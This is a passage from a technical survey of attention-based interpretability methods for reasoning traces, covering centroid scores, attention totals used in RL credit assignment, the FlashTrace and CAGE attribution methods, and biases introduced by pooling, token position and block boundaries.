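Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Answer Tokens Read Reasoning Traces?*, turned the diagonal path into a number. They used R1-Distill-Llama-8B, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen3-4B-Thinking, and concentrated on the middle to late layers. For each answer token *i*, they rescale its weights on the *T* trace tokens to sum to one, which removes the influence of a sink outside the trace. They then compute the average position of its attention, the centroid:

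$$y_i = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{T} (j/T)\,A_{ij}}{\sum_{j=1}^{T} A_{ij}}$$

A centroid near 0 means that the token attends mainly to the start of the trace, and one near 1 means the end. With *n* answer tokens, *x*<sub>i</sub> = *i*/*n* is the token's own position in the answer. Chen and colleagues measure forward movement by the correlation between *x* and *y*, and by how closely the centroids follow the diagonal:

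$$\text{diagonal score} = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i - x_i)^2}$$

The diagonal score needs a baseline. If every answer token spreads its attention evenly over the trace, all the centroids are about 0.5 and the score is still 0.71. A centroid can also fall in a place that receives no attention. For example, a token that attends equally to positions 0.1 and 0.9, and nowhere else, has its centroid at 0.5.

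A third measure detects scattered reading within short stretches of the answer. For each answer token, it takes the smallest set of trace tokens that together receive 70% of that token's attention. It then slides a window along the answer and counts the windows in which these positions move forward with a correlation above 0.4. According to the appendix, the window is 20% of the length of the trace, so no window fits if the trace is more than five times as long as the answer. An analyst working on long traces would have to set the window as a share of the answer's length instead.

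Chen and colleagues also asked three people to judge whether the attention in R1-Distill-Llama-8B's solutions to GSM8K problems moved forward and returned to key steps. Leaving out three solutions on which the annotators disagreed, the results were:

| Sample | Correct answers with the pattern | Wrong answers with the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 200 random solutions | 159 of 171 (93%) | 3 of 26 (12%) |
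| 50 correct and 50 wrong solutions | 48 of 50 (96%) | 4 of 50 (8%) |

In wrong solutions, the attention was usually scattered, or the centroid stayed in one region. The difference is large, but the paper does not report whether the annotators knew which answers were correct, and it does not compare correct and wrong solutions of equal length. Wrong solutions may have longer traces with more detours, which would make the attention look less orderly even if the model used it in the same way.

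Trace length seems to matter. R1-Distill-Llama-8B's outputs averaged 5,801 characters (perhaps 1,500 to 1,900 tokens) on GSM8K, and the attention analysis used a prompt for concise reasoning. The diagonal was broader and less regular on MATH-500, where outputs averaged 10,381 characters (roughly 2,600 to 3,500 tokens). The paper has no attention plots for traces of tens of thousands of tokens.

Chen and colleagues then tried to use the pattern to improve the models. They combined the measures of movement with scores for whether attention goes to steps that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro labelled correct or misleading. By combined score, they kept the highest 700 of 875 correct solutions and the lowest 700 of 875 wrong ones. They used the difference between the two groups' average activations as a steering vector, which they added to the model's activations while it wrote.

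On GSM8K, the best version raised R1-Distill-Llama-8B's accuracy from 85.8% to 88.4%. Most of this gain did not depend on the attention scores, because the same steering technique reached 87.5% with randomly chosen correct and wrong solutions. Steering only while the model wrote its answer, which best isolates how the answer uses a finished trace, gave 86.6%. That gain of about 11 problems out of 1,319 is small enough to be chance. The two groups also differed in correctness, not only in attention, so a gain in accuracy does not show that forward-moving attention caused it.

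### One row from a longer trace

Lei, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Reasoning via Insight Replay*, needed only the answer token's row from each head. Qwen3-8B's traces on their 60 AIME competition problems averaged 16,731 tokens. At that length, one row for each of the model's 1,152 heads takes 39 MB. A larger model marked five to seven key insights in each trace, and they measured in the last attention layer the average attention logit from the answer token to each insight.

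Lei and colleagues then inserted blank filler between the insight and the answer. When the distance grew by 40%, the average logit fell by 19.2% in Qwen3-8B and by 3.3% in Gemma-4-31B-it. They used logits because attention weights shrink when more tokens share the same total. But an equal fall in every logit of the row would leave the weights unchanged, so we can't work out from the 19.2% how much of its attention share the insight lost. An analyst who saved the row's log-sum-exp along with the logits could calculate that loss too.

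### What answer rows leave out

Suppose a model plans a calculation, carries it out, writes "so the result is 23" and then gives 23 as its answer. The answer may attend only to the last line of the trace. Its row would then not show that the result depends on the plan and the calculation. Those links are in the rows of earlier tokens, which the analyst has not kept.

This is a realistic worry, because the end of a trace often contains most of what the answer needs. *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) found that keeping only the final line preserved most of the trace's contribution to short-answer accuracy for Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B. When Lei and colleagues replaced Qwen3-8B's full traces with the key insights, which averaged 236 tokens, the probability of the correct answer fell only from 0.51 to 0.39. Strong attention to the last lines is therefore expected, and is weak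 evidence of how the model reached its conclusion. An analyst can next look up the last line's rows, then the rows of the sentences it attends to, or use a method that automatically follows influence back through the trace.

### One number per token

Totals cover the whole trace but keep only a summary of each row or column. *Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2025) uses one total for how far back a token attends and another for how much attention it receives from later tokens. The paper first sorts the heads by average attention distance, where the distance to each earlier token is weighted by the attention that token receives. It classes the 30% of heads with the shortest distances as local and the 30% with the longest as global, then averages the attention matrices within each group.

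The windowed average attention distance of token *t* uses the local heads and counts any distance above *W* as *W*:

$$\text{WAAD}_t = \sum_{s \le t} A^{\text{local}}_{ts}\,\min(t-s,\,W)$$

The future attention influence of token *s* is the average attention it receives from a set of later tokens 𝒯(*s*) in the global heads:

$$\text{FAI}_s = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}(s)|}\sum_{t \in \mathcal{T}(s)} A^{\text{global}}_{ts}$$

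In the four-token example from the first section, "even" gives weights of 0.53, 0.20, 0.07 and 0.20 to tokens at distances 3, 2, 1 and 0. Its average distance is 2.06, or 1.53 if *W* is 2. The token "x" receives 0.67 from "is" and 0.20 from "even", so its future influence over these two tokens is 0.435.

For training, Li and colleagues set *W* to 10 and let 𝒯(*s*) run from 10 to 100 tokens after *s*. With these settings, both totals are cheap to compute even for a very long trace. Because each row sums to one, the first formula can be rewritten as

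$$\text{WAAD}_t = W - \sum_{k=0}^{W-1}(W-k)\,A^{\text{local}}_{t,\,t-k}$$

which needs only ten weights per row. The future influence needs 91 weights per token. For a trace of 32,768 tokens, that is about 3 million weights per head instead of 537 million, and an analyst can rebuild them from the log-sum-exp. Only the sorting of heads by average distance needs complete rows.

However, the short range changes what the influence score measures. Li's training score stops at 100 tokens, while the vertical attention scores of Bogdan and colleagues skip the next three or four sentences, or about 100 tokens. The two scores therefore cover almost entirely different parts of the matrix. If the model returns to a definition 5,000 tokens later, the definition's training score in Li's method does not increase.

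Li and colleagues first studied the totals in Qwen3-4B-Base on GSM8K, whose solutions are short, and calculated the influence score through to the end of each response. Tokens that attend far back often come at the start of a phrase, where the model is less certain what to write next. Of the peaks in future influence, 53% fell on or just after a peak in attention distance, compared with 37% expected by chance. Li and colleagues describe this as a rhythm in which the model first plans a step and then writes an "anchor" that later tokens attend to. The link is loose, since nearly half of the influence peaks do not fit this pattern. Commas, full stops and line breaks also receive high attention across many layers and heads, so a high score does not always mark an important idea.

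To test the influence score, Li and colleagues replaced single tokens in solutions to 70 problems and let the model continue from there. The new continuations shared fewer content words with the original when the replaced token had a high score (an overlap of 0.53) than when it had a low one (0.63). In one solution, changing "much" to "many" led the model to a different method, while changing "over" to "in" left the rest of the solution the same.

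### Using the totals in training

Li and colleagues use their totals mainly to improve reinforcement learning. The standard method in the study, GRPO, has the model attempt a problem several times and rewards or penalises every token of an attempt equally. Li and colleagues multiply the reward or penalty by 1.5 for tokens with high scores. The version that worked best combines both totals and moves part of the extra credit from an anchor to the token that introduces it.

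Li and colleagues use one copy of the model to generate text and another to learn from it. Both run on fused kernels, which don't return attention weights, so they keep a third copy that does and run each finished response through it once. They take the weights from five evenly spaced layers in the middle third of the network. This adds 2.2% to the time of a training step for Qwen3-4B at 1,024 tokens and 3.3% at 8,192. The five layers' matrices take about 21 GB for a single 8,192-token response. At 32,768 tokens they would take 344 GB, so it would be better to compute the totals block by block.

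The table shows average scores on five mathematics benchmarks:

| Model and maximum length | GRPO | Extra credit for random tokens | Extra credit from both totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base, 1,024 tokens | 37.1 | 37.1 | 39.2 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, 1,024 tokens | 39.4 | 39.6 | 43.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, 8,192 tokens | 44.8 | 44.7 | 47.3 |

The comparison with random tokens shows that the choice of tokens matters, not just the stronger rewards. Giving the extra credit to the lowest-scoring 40% of tokens instead reduced the 8B model's average to 32.5. The paper doesn't report a range of results over repeated training runs, so the exact size of the gains is uncertain.

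The choice of heads also mattered. When Li and colleagues averaged over all heads in the sampled layers instead of separating local from global ones, the 4B model scored 36.5, slightly below plain GRPO. They preferred the shorter limit for most experiments because long-range dependencies can weaken their method's effect. The gains at 8,192 tokens are encouraging, but that limit is only a quarter of the 32,768 tokens in the storage example.

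Totals also don't show which token attended to which. The 0.435 for "x" would be the same if "is" and "even" had each given it 0.435, but most of the attention comes from "is". In a long trace, a token can reach the same total through weak attention from thousands of later tokens or strong attention from one passage that uses it. An analyst can recover some of this detail by dividing the trace into, say, eight stretches and keeping a separate total for the attention from each. At 32,768 tokens, this takes 2 GB for all heads of the 14B model and shows roughly which part of the later text attended to a token, but not which sentence.

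## Tracing influence through a span of tokens: FlashTrace

An answer's attention rows often lead only to the last lines of the trace, so an analyst has to follow the links further back, step by step. *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a paper at the ICML machine-learning conference, automates this search with a method called FlashTrace. The method replaces attention weights with an estimate of how much each token contributes to the model's internal state, and it can explain thousands of target tokens in one step. The figures below come from the paper's fourth version, dated 29 May 2026.

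### From weights to contributions

An attention weight determines how much of a token's value vector enters the output, but the vector itself may be long or short. Each head also multiplies its output by a matrix before passing it on. If *x*<sub>j</sub> is the normalised state of token *j* at the start of a layer, both steps fit into one transformed value vector:

$$v_j = x_j W_V W_O, \qquad \text{contribution of } j \text{ to } i = A_{ij}\,v_j$$

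In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) measured the length of these vectors in BERT, an older model that reads a whole text at once, using 992 Wikipedia passages averaging 122 tokens. BERT gives very large weights to the separator token between paragraphs, but the separator's vectors tended to be short where its weights were large (rank correlation −0.69), so it contributed little. This fits the view that attention sinks are a way of doing nothing, at least in BERT. Ordinary tokens showed almost no such relationship (−0.06). In a typical head, the lengths varied by about 22% around their average, so the correction matters most for sinks and punctuation.

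Length alone ignores direction. Two long contributions that point in opposite directions leave the output almost unchanged. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, therefore compare each contribution *z* with the total *y*:

$$\text{proximity}(z, y) = \max\big(0,\ \lVert y\rVert_1 - \lVert y - z\rVert_1\big)$$

Here ‖*y*‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of *y*'s coordinates. The proximity is the amount by which this sum would shrink without *z*. Dividing each proximity by the total of all proximities gives every token a share. Suppose that three tokens contribute to an output:

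| Token | Weight | Transformed value vector | Contribution | Proximity | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | (0.1, 0) | (0.06, 0) | 0.06 | 8% |
| 2 | 0.3 | (2, 1) | (0.6, 0.3) | 0.70 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.1 | (1, −1) | (0.1, −0.1) | 0 | 0% |

The output is (0.76, 0.2). Token 1 has the largest weight but only 8% of the influence. Token 3 scores zero because it raises one coordinate and lowers the other by the same amount. A token that mainly works against the result also scores zero, so proximity cannot identify sentences that made an outcome less likely.

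*Information Flow Routes* (Ferrando and Voita, 2024) uses this measure to trace a single prediction. It treats the model as a network of token states linked by attention heads, feed-forward networks and residual connections, which carry a token's state unchanged past the heads and feed-forward networks. The program starts at the last layer, keeps every link whose share exceeds a threshold, and repeats the procedure for the states below. This needs only one forward pass. On 50 short sentences in GPT-2 small, it took 5 seconds, compared with 8 minutes for an automated search that used activation patching.

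### Summing the weights first

Information Flow Routes explains one token at a time, which is slow for a target of thousands of tokens. FlashTrace treats the target span *S* as a unit. It adds up the states of all tokens in the span and asks how close each earlier token's total contribution comes to this sum. The transformed value vector of a source token *j* does not depend on which token attends to it, so it can move outside the sum:

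$$\sum_{i \in S} A_{ij}\,v_j = v_j \sum_{i \in S} A_{ij}$$

If three answer tokens give weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2 to a token with the vector (2, 1), the program adds the weights to get 0.6 and multiplies the vector by that sum once, which gives (1.2, 0.6). It then computes one proximity for the whole span instead of one for each answer token.

For a span of *M* tokens, a context of *N* tokens and vectors of length *D*, tracing every target token separately takes about *M* × *N* × *D* operations per head. FlashTrace needs *M* × *N* additions for the weights and *N* × *D* operations for the vectors. With a span of 5,000 tokens and vectors of length 4,096, FlashTrace reduces the number of operations by a factor of about 2,250.

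FlashTrace repeats the calculation in every layer, includes the residual connection and the feed-forward network, and adds up the normalised scores. In a late layer, a token's state contains information that earlier layers brought in from other tokens. FlashTrace attributes all of that information to the position that holds it, regardless of where it came from.

The measured speed-up is large, though smaller than expected from the operation count. For a span of 5,000 tokens after a 100-token prompt, FlashTrace took less than 20 seconds, while Information Flow Routes, applied to each token in turn, took more than 38 minutes. Both ran on five 80 GB A800 GPUs. Pan and colleagues report a speed-up of more than 130 times.

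Most of this advantage disappears when the final answer is short. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several paragraphs, FlashTrace took 9.1 seconds for a 4,096-token context and Information Flow Routes took 12.7. AttnLRP, which passes relevance scores backwards through the layers, took 2.6 seconds.

### When reasoning tokens absorb the attribution

Reasoning makes it harder to trace an answer back to the prompt. Pan and colleagues illustrate this with variable tracking, a task from the RULER benchmark in which the model must follow assignments such as X2 = X1 through irrelevant text. They had Qwen3-8B answer once directly and once after writing out its reasoning, then ranked the prompt tokens by attribution. The recovery rate, the fraction of the relevant tokens that appeared in the top 10%, fell from 26% without reasoning to 9% with it. The share of attribution that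 reached the prompt fell from 19% to 7%.

A random ranking would recover 10% on average, so with reasoning the attribution was no better than chance. But this pilot used only one example, and the paper is inconsistent about the attribution method. The main text names AttnLRP, while an appendix describes deleting parts of the input and measuring the effect. The result illustrates the problem but doesn't establish how large it usually is.

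The low share may be correct, because the last steps of the trace influence the answer most directly and a one-step attribution measures only direct influence. To reach the prompt, FlashTrace runs a second step, or hop. Hop 0 scores every earlier token by its influence on the answer. Hop 1 takes the whole trace as its target, but weights each reasoning token by its score from hop 0. Since these weights are ordinary numbers, the program can still add up the attention first.

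Let **w**<sup>(k)</sup> be the scores from hop *k*, which sum to one, and ρ<sub>k</sub> the part of them that falls on the reasoning. The final scores for the prompt are

$$\mathbf{w}_{\text{final}} = \mathbf{w}^{(0)}_{\text{prompt}} + \rho_0\,\mathbf{w}^{(1)}_{\text{prompt}} + \rho_0\rho_1\,\mathbf{w}^{(2)}_{\text{prompt}} + \dots$$

Each hop thus passes on only the share that earlier hops left on the reasoning. Suppose a prompt has two sentences and the trace has two steps:

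| Hop | Prompt sentence 1 | Prompt sentence 2 | Reasoning step 1 | Reasoning step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, from the answer | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| 1, from the weighted reasoning | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

After hop 0, each of the two prompt sentences has 0.05 of the attribution and the reasoning has 0.90. Hop 1 distributes this 0.90. The first prompt sentence ends up with 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.40 = 0.41 and the second with 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.14. The remaining 0.45 stays on the reasoning, and hop 2 would distribute it.

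Pan and colleagues use one hop in all their main experiments. The final result covers only the prompt, but the program also computes scores for the reasoning tokens along the way. An analyst who wants to find the important steps of a trace should keep those scores.

### How well the scores identify the relevant text

In the hardest variable-tracking test, the model had to follow a chain of ten assignments. FlashTrace recovered 51.4% of the relevant tokens, compared with 15.5% for Information Flow Routes and 17.3% for AttnLRP. This is strong evidence that FlashTrace can find a chain of facts in the prompt. For each task, Pan and colleagues used 100 examples that Qwen3-8B had answered correctly, with prompts of 1,024 tokens.

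The results were less impressive when the model had to look up several separate facts. With two facts, FlashTrace recovered 48.3% of the relevant tokens and Information Flow Routes 47.1%. With eight, FlashTrace recovered 7.5%, below the 10% expected by chance. One possible reason, which Pan and colleagues mention in their analysis of failures, is that when evidence is spread over many tokens, each gets a small share and can drop out of the top ranks.

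Competition problems from MATH have no labels showing which words are relevant, so Pan and colleagues used a deletion test called RISE. They masked prompt tokens in twenty steps, starting with the highest-scoring, and averaged the probability that the model would still produce the original text. A lower value means the method found tokens the output depended on. FlashTrace scored 0.348 and Information Flow Routes 0.354, a difference too small to mean much without error bars. FlashTrace did better by a wider margin (0.446 against 0.490) on MAS, a variant that also penalises scores out of proportion to the tokens' effect.

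Both tests measure the probability of the trace and the answer together. A method can therefore score well by finding parts of the prompt that shaped the reasoning, even if the answer did not depend on that reasoning.

The most informative comparison uses MoreHopQA, whose questions add a further step to a multi-hop question, such as counting the letters in a name. Pan and colleagues compared FlashTrace with exhaustive tracing, which applies Information Flow Routes to every reasoning token separately and follows the results back. Together with their test of different numbers of hops, this gives four RISE values (lower is better):

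| Treatment of target tokens | From the answer only | Traced through the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Separately, token by token | 0.146 | 0.116 |
| As one summed span (FlashTrace) | 0.127 | 0.128 |

Tracing through the reasoning clearly improves attribution when the program treats tokens separately. FlashTrace's extra hop doesn't improve RISE and improves MAS only slightly, from 0.209 to 0.205. With three hops, RISE rises to 0.133. Pan and colleagues write that attribution without recursion performs poorly and that one hop significantly improves it, but their figures don't support this. Summing the span may lose detail that recursion depends on, although differences this small could be due to chance. The large advantage in variable tracking could still come from recursion, but the paper tests different numbers of hops only on MoreHopQA.

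Exhaustive tracing took 11.2 seconds per example and FlashTrace took 0.72. For traces this short, exhaustive tracing is fast enough to use and gives better results. The reduction "from hours to seconds" described in one of the paper's table captions applies only to much longer spans.

The choice of target also matters a lot. On HotpotQA, attributing only the last token of the response lowered the recovery rate from 38.4% to 16.1%. An analyst who examines a single answer token could therefore miss much of the relevant text, even if the method works well.

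### How opposite contributions cancel

Summing the target states before measuring proximity differs from measuring proximity for each target and averaging the results. Suppose the span has two tokens. Source A contributes (3, 0) to the first, source B contributes (−3, 0) to the second, and source C contributes (0, 1) to both. The target states are then (3, 1) and (−3, 1).

| Source | Average share, targets treated separately | Share after summing the targets |
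|---|---|---|
| A | 37.5% | 0% |
| B | 37.5% | 0% |
| C | 25% | 100% |

The summed target is (0, 2). Removing A's contribution gives (−3, 2), which is longer, so A's proximity is zero. B's proximity is zero for the same reason. FlashTrace would therefore miss the two sources with the largest effect on individual tokens and assign all the influence to C.

Within one head, a source's contributions to different targets cannot cancel each other, because attention weights are positive and the contributions all point in the same direction. But the states of the targets themselves may point in many directions, since a long trace contains definitions, calculations, doubts and corrections. Their sum would then mainly reflect what the tokens have in common. This could favour sources that contribute a little to every token over a definition that only one passage uses.

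Pan and colleagues acknowledge that cancellation is possible but report that it did not harm their results. Summing even did better when they attributed from the answer alone (0.127 against 0.146). But answers are short, and cancellation is more likely when the target is a whole trace. They also observe that formatting and connecting words can receive more attribution than their meaning justifies. When evidence is diffuse, they advise treating the scores as a rough guide to where it is.

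A compromise is to compute proximity separately for each sentence of the trace and add up the scores. At 29 tokens per sentence, this takes about 1/29 as many vector operations as computing it for each token. Contributions could cancel only within a sentence. Comparing the result with the single-span version would show how much cancellation matters for a given trace.

### Using FlashTrace on a long trace

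FlashTrace's computation grows linearly with context length, as Pan and colleagues state, but only if the target span has a fixed length. In hop 1, the target is the whole trace, so the number of attention weights to add up grows with the square of the trace's length. By the paper's own formula, these additions outnumber the vector operations once the span has more tokens than the model's vectors have entries, typically a few thousand, although Pan and colleagues call the additions negligible by comparison. Even on HotpotQA, doubling the context from 2,048 to 4,096 tokens made FlashTrace 2.5 times slower.

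The published algorithm also stores the attention matrices of all layers, which is impractical for a long trace. The fourth version of the paper adds an option to recompute them layer by layer. For Qwen3-4B at 2,048 tokens, recomputing cut peak memory from 35.4 to 13.4 GiB and increased the time from 2.0 to 2.8 seconds. At 32,768 tokens, the program would also have to split each layer's attention matrices into blocks of rows.

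Such a block-by-block version needs to store only one weighted total per source token in each head. Hop 0 requires only the answer's rows, while hop 1 requires every row of the trace and cannot start until hop 0 has computed the weights. Each further hop requires another pass over the full triangle of attention weights.

The evidence that the scores are accurate comes from much shorter texts. Pan and colleagues grouped examples by reasoning length and found stable results, but the groups cover only hundreds of tokens. When they extended the context to 4,096 tokens on HotpotQA, FlashTrace's RISE value improved from 0.036 to 0.025, which they take as a sign that the method is reliable on long contexts. The values for Information Flow Routes (0.059 to 0.040) and AttnLRP (0.383 to 0.232) improved by a similar proportion. The timing test went up to 5,000 generated tokens, but no accuracy test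 used reasoning that long.

### CAGE: a graph of sentences

*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) addresses the same problem with a method called CAGE. It divides the text into sentences and builds a graph that links each generated sentence to all earlier ones. Any attribution method can supply the link strengths. CAGE sets negative strengths to zero and rescales the rest so that the strengths of the links into each generated sentence sum to one.

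Suppose the links for the two-sentence prompt and two-step trace are as follows:

| Influence on ↓ from → | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Reasoning 1 | Reasoning 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | – | – |
| Reasoning 2 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | – |
| Answer | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

The first prompt sentence has no direct influence on the answer. But it influences reasoning step 1, which influences the answer both directly and through step 2. Multiplying the links along each route and adding the products gives 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.552. The second prompt sentence gets the remaining 0.448. With **A** for the square matrix of links and **I** for the identity matrix, CAGE computes the total over all routes at once:

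$$\mathbf{Y} = \mathbf{A} + \mathbf{A}^2 + \mathbf{A}^3 + \dots = \mathbf{A}(\mathbf{I} - \mathbf{A})^{-1}$$

Implementers should use this formula rather than an earlier equation in the paper, for a single output, which includes only routes with at most one intermediate sentence. In the example, the earlier equation would give the prompt sentences 0.16 and 0.35, but the paper says these values should sum to one.

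CAGE follows every route back to the prompt, whereas FlashTrace with one hop leaves part of the attribution on the trace. CAGE's graph also shows which sentence leads to which, so it is more useful for studying the structure of an argument. Once the links are available, the calculation is quick even for a trace of 1,130 sentences.

Obtaining the links takes the most computation. The most direct method in Walker and Ewetz's tests masks one sentence at a time and measures how much less likely the later text becomes. If one forward pass scores all the later sentences, a trace of 1,130 sentences needs about 1,130 passes. Links based on attention would need only one pass but would have the weaknesses of attention weights.

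Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on four Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. On simple arithmetic problems with irrelevant sentences added, they measured the fraction of original sentences whose attribution was between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share. For Qwen3-8B, CAGE raised this fraction from 0.230 to 0.425 with links from masking, but made almost no difference (0.582 and 0.580) with links from integrated gradients, a method based on the model's derivatives.

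This measure gives higher scores when attribution is spread evenly over the original sentences, whether or not the calculation uses them all equally. Since following more routes tends to spread attribution out, the measure may favour CAGE. This objection applies less to the deletion tests, where CAGE did better than direct attribution in every comparison, by an average of 16% for arithmetic and 11% for the other two tasks. The texts, like those used to test FlashTrace, were far shorter than a long reasoning trace.

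Setting negative links to zero keeps the totals stable but removes information. If a sentence raises a doubt that makes the first answer less likely, CAGE gives it no influence on that answer. Walker and Ewetz tried keeping the negative values and leaving out the rescaling. Signs then flipped along the routes, positive and negative influences cancelled, and some totals became extremely large. On 100 MoreHopQA examples with Qwen3-8B, RISE worsened from 0.186 to 0.214.

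*DeltaTrace* avoids this trade-off by starting from a measured effect. It scores the same response twice, once with the original prompt and once with selected prompt tokens masked. It then divides the difference among the masked tokens, giving positive shares to those that made the response more likely and negative shares to those that made it less likely. The shares add up to the measured difference, even after an analyst groups the tokens into sentences. Because the response stays fixed, the result describes how the prompt supports the existing trace, not what the model would have written without the masked tokens.

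Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) present AttriCoT in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. The method uses the probabilities the model assigns to the text, rather than attention weights or other internal data, to estimate how strongly the parts of a trace influence one another. The number of forward passes grows in proportion to the number of parts. They report that AttriCoT's attributions reflected the model's behaviour better than those of alternative methods across five datasets and four reasoning models. Such a method could provide an independent check on FlashTrace's scores for a trace of moderate length.

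## How pooling, position and length change the result

The methods so far all reduce attention to a score for each token, sentence or block, and each score depends partly on how the analyst computes it. One sentence can outrank another because it is shorter or comes earlier, and the same head can look eight times more selective in a long trace than in a short one. The examples below use invented numbers to show how large these effects can be. The short trace has 4,208 tokens and 144 sentences, and the long one has 32,768 tokens and about 1,130 sentences.

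### Mean, sum or maximum

Suppose that one token in an earlier sentence draws 0.5 of every later token's attention and the rest of the sentence draws none. If the sentence has 5 tokens, its mean attention per token is 0.1. If it has 50, the mean is only 0.01, although the later text attends to both sentences equally. The sum over the sentence's tokens and the maximum are 0.5 in both cases. If every token in both sentences draws 0.01 instead, the sum is the measure that depends on length:

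| Attention to the sentence | Tokens | Mean | Sum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token draws 0.5 | 5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| One token draws 0.5 | 50 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Every token draws 0.01 | 5 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Every token draws 0.01 | 50 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.01 |

The sum measures what share of the later text's attention goes to a sentence. Attention should be summed only over the earlier sentence's tokens and averaged over the later sentence's tokens, or the result will also grow with the later sentence's length. The mean shows how much attention a typical token in the sentence attracts. The maximum shows whether two sentences have at least one strong link.

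To see which of the two patterns in the table a head resembles, an analyst can plot the logarithm of each sentence's sum against the logarithm of its length. A slope near 1 means attention spreads evenly over a sentence's tokens, so the mean is the fairer comparison. A slope near 0 means one token, such as the full stop, draws most of the attention, so the sum is fairer. The choice matters for the results of Bogdan and colleagues, who used means, because planning and checking sentences are often shorter than calculations. If planning sentences still rank above calculations with sums, sentence length does not explain the difference.

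The maximum has its own bias towards longer sentences, because a larger set of weights is more likely to contain a large one by chance. Two 5-token sentences have 25 pairs of tokens between them, and two 50-token sentences have 2,500. If the weights were random draws from an exponential distribution, the largest would on average be 3.8 times the mean weight for the short sentences and 8.4 times for the long ones.

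The same choice arises when combining heads. If one head in a layer of 40 gives a sentence 0.5 of its attention and the other 39 give it 0.005, the average is 0.017. A sentence that gets 0.005 from every head averages 0.005, so averaging shrinks a hundredfold difference in one head to a factor of 3.5. *DashAttention* (2026) argues that a related problem occurs in fast attention methods, where combining the softmax weights of several heads spreads the attention out again, even if the method later keeps only the top few entries.

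*Speculative Prefill* (2025), which uses a small model to estimate which tokens in a prompt matter, takes the maximum over heads and layers to make salient tokens stand out. It then takes the mean over the attending tokens so that each contributes equally. This combination suits a search for candidates, but a maximum over 1,920 heads also picks up tokens that only one head attends to strongly. Keeping the heads separate for as long as storage allows is safer.

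### Blocks that cut across sentences

Fixed blocks avoid the problem of unequal lengths. If every block has 32 tokens, the mean is the sum divided by 32, so both rank the blocks in the same order. However, block boundaries do not match sentence boundaries. A block of 32 tokens has 31 places after its first token where a new sentence can start, so with an average sentence length of 29 tokens, it overlaps 1 + 31/29 ≈ 2.1 sentences on average. A block of 64 overlaps 3.2 and a block of 128 overlaps 5.4.

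A 29-token sentence fits in one 32-token block only if it starts at one of the block's first four positions. The other seven-eighths of such sentences span two blocks. If later tokens attend evenly to the whole sentence and the boundary falls in the middle, each block's mean attention is slightly less than half the sentence's mean. The peak therefore becomes wider and lower, and its height depends on where the boundary falls.

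Mixed blocks also make it harder to compare kinds of sentences. Rosser and colleagues gave each 32-token block a single label. An eight-token remark such as "Wait, let me check that again" may share a block with 24 tokens of arithmetic. If the label is "active computation", attention to the remark counts as attention to a calculation. This may be one reason computation scored so much higher in their shorter traces than in *Thought Anchors*.

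To check for boundary effects, the analyst can shift all the boundaries by half a block and compare the peaks. For exact block sums, it is better to save one running total per token and add up the totals by sentence afterwards, so the analyst doesn't have to choose boundaries during the compute-heavy pass.

### Early and late positions

A sentence's position affects its score even when the head has no preference for any content. Suppose that a head spreads its attention evenly, so that token *i* gives a weight of 1/*i* to itself and to every earlier token. The average weight that token *j* receives from itself and all later tokens in a trace of *T* tokens is

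$$u_j = \frac{1}{T-j+1}\sum_{i=j}^{T}\frac{1}{i} \approx \frac{1}{T}\cdot\frac{-\ln x}{1-x}, \qquad x = j/T$$

because the sum of 1/*i* from *j* to *T* is close to ln(*T*/*j*). For a token a tenth of the way into the trace, this gives 2.303/0.9 = 2.56, divided by *T*. For a token nine tenths of the way in, it gives 0.105/0.1 = 1.05, also divided by *T*. The early token therefore scores 2.4 times as high, purely because of the dilution of attention in later rows.

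Using totals instead of averages would raise the ratio to 22 (2.303 against 0.105), because the early token also has nine times as many later tokens. *KVpop* (Hauzenberger, Schmidinger and colleagues, 2026), a method for discarding parts of the key-value cache, therefore divides each token's total by the number of later queries. This leaves the factor of 2.4.

Dividing each weight by its value under even attention corrects for the remaining factor. That value is 1/*i*, so this means multiplying every weight in row *i* by *i* before averaging the column. A result of 1 then means that the token received an even share, regardless of its position. If a question precedes the trace, *i* must also count the question's tokens. In a layer with a sliding window, *i* is capped at the window size.

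The training procedure in *KVpop* offers an efficient way to do this. It computes column totals by calling a fused kernel a second time with the queries and keys exchanged, and subtracts each original query's log-sum-exp from its logits. The log-sum-exp that the kernel returns is then the logarithm of each key's column total, and the full matrix never exists in memory. To correct for position, an analyst only has to add log *i* to each term:

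$$\log \sum_{i} i\,A_{ij} = \log \sum_{i} \exp\big(s_{ij} - L_i + \log i\big)$$

Hauzenberger and colleagues use the log-sum-exp of a pruned softmax as an approximation, but note that the log-sum-exp of the full softmax would make the totals exact.

This correction accounts for dilution but not for the opposite bias, which comes from attention to recent text. If a head's weights are proportional to 1/(distance + 1), the token nine tenths of the way through a 4,208-token trace has a corrected score 5.4 times as high as the token one tenth of the way through, so the bias now favours later tokens instead of earlier ones. In this example, leaving out the nearest 117 tokens, about the four-sentence gap that Bogdan and colleagues used, lowers the ratio only to 3.8, which removes a little over a third of the excess over equal scores.

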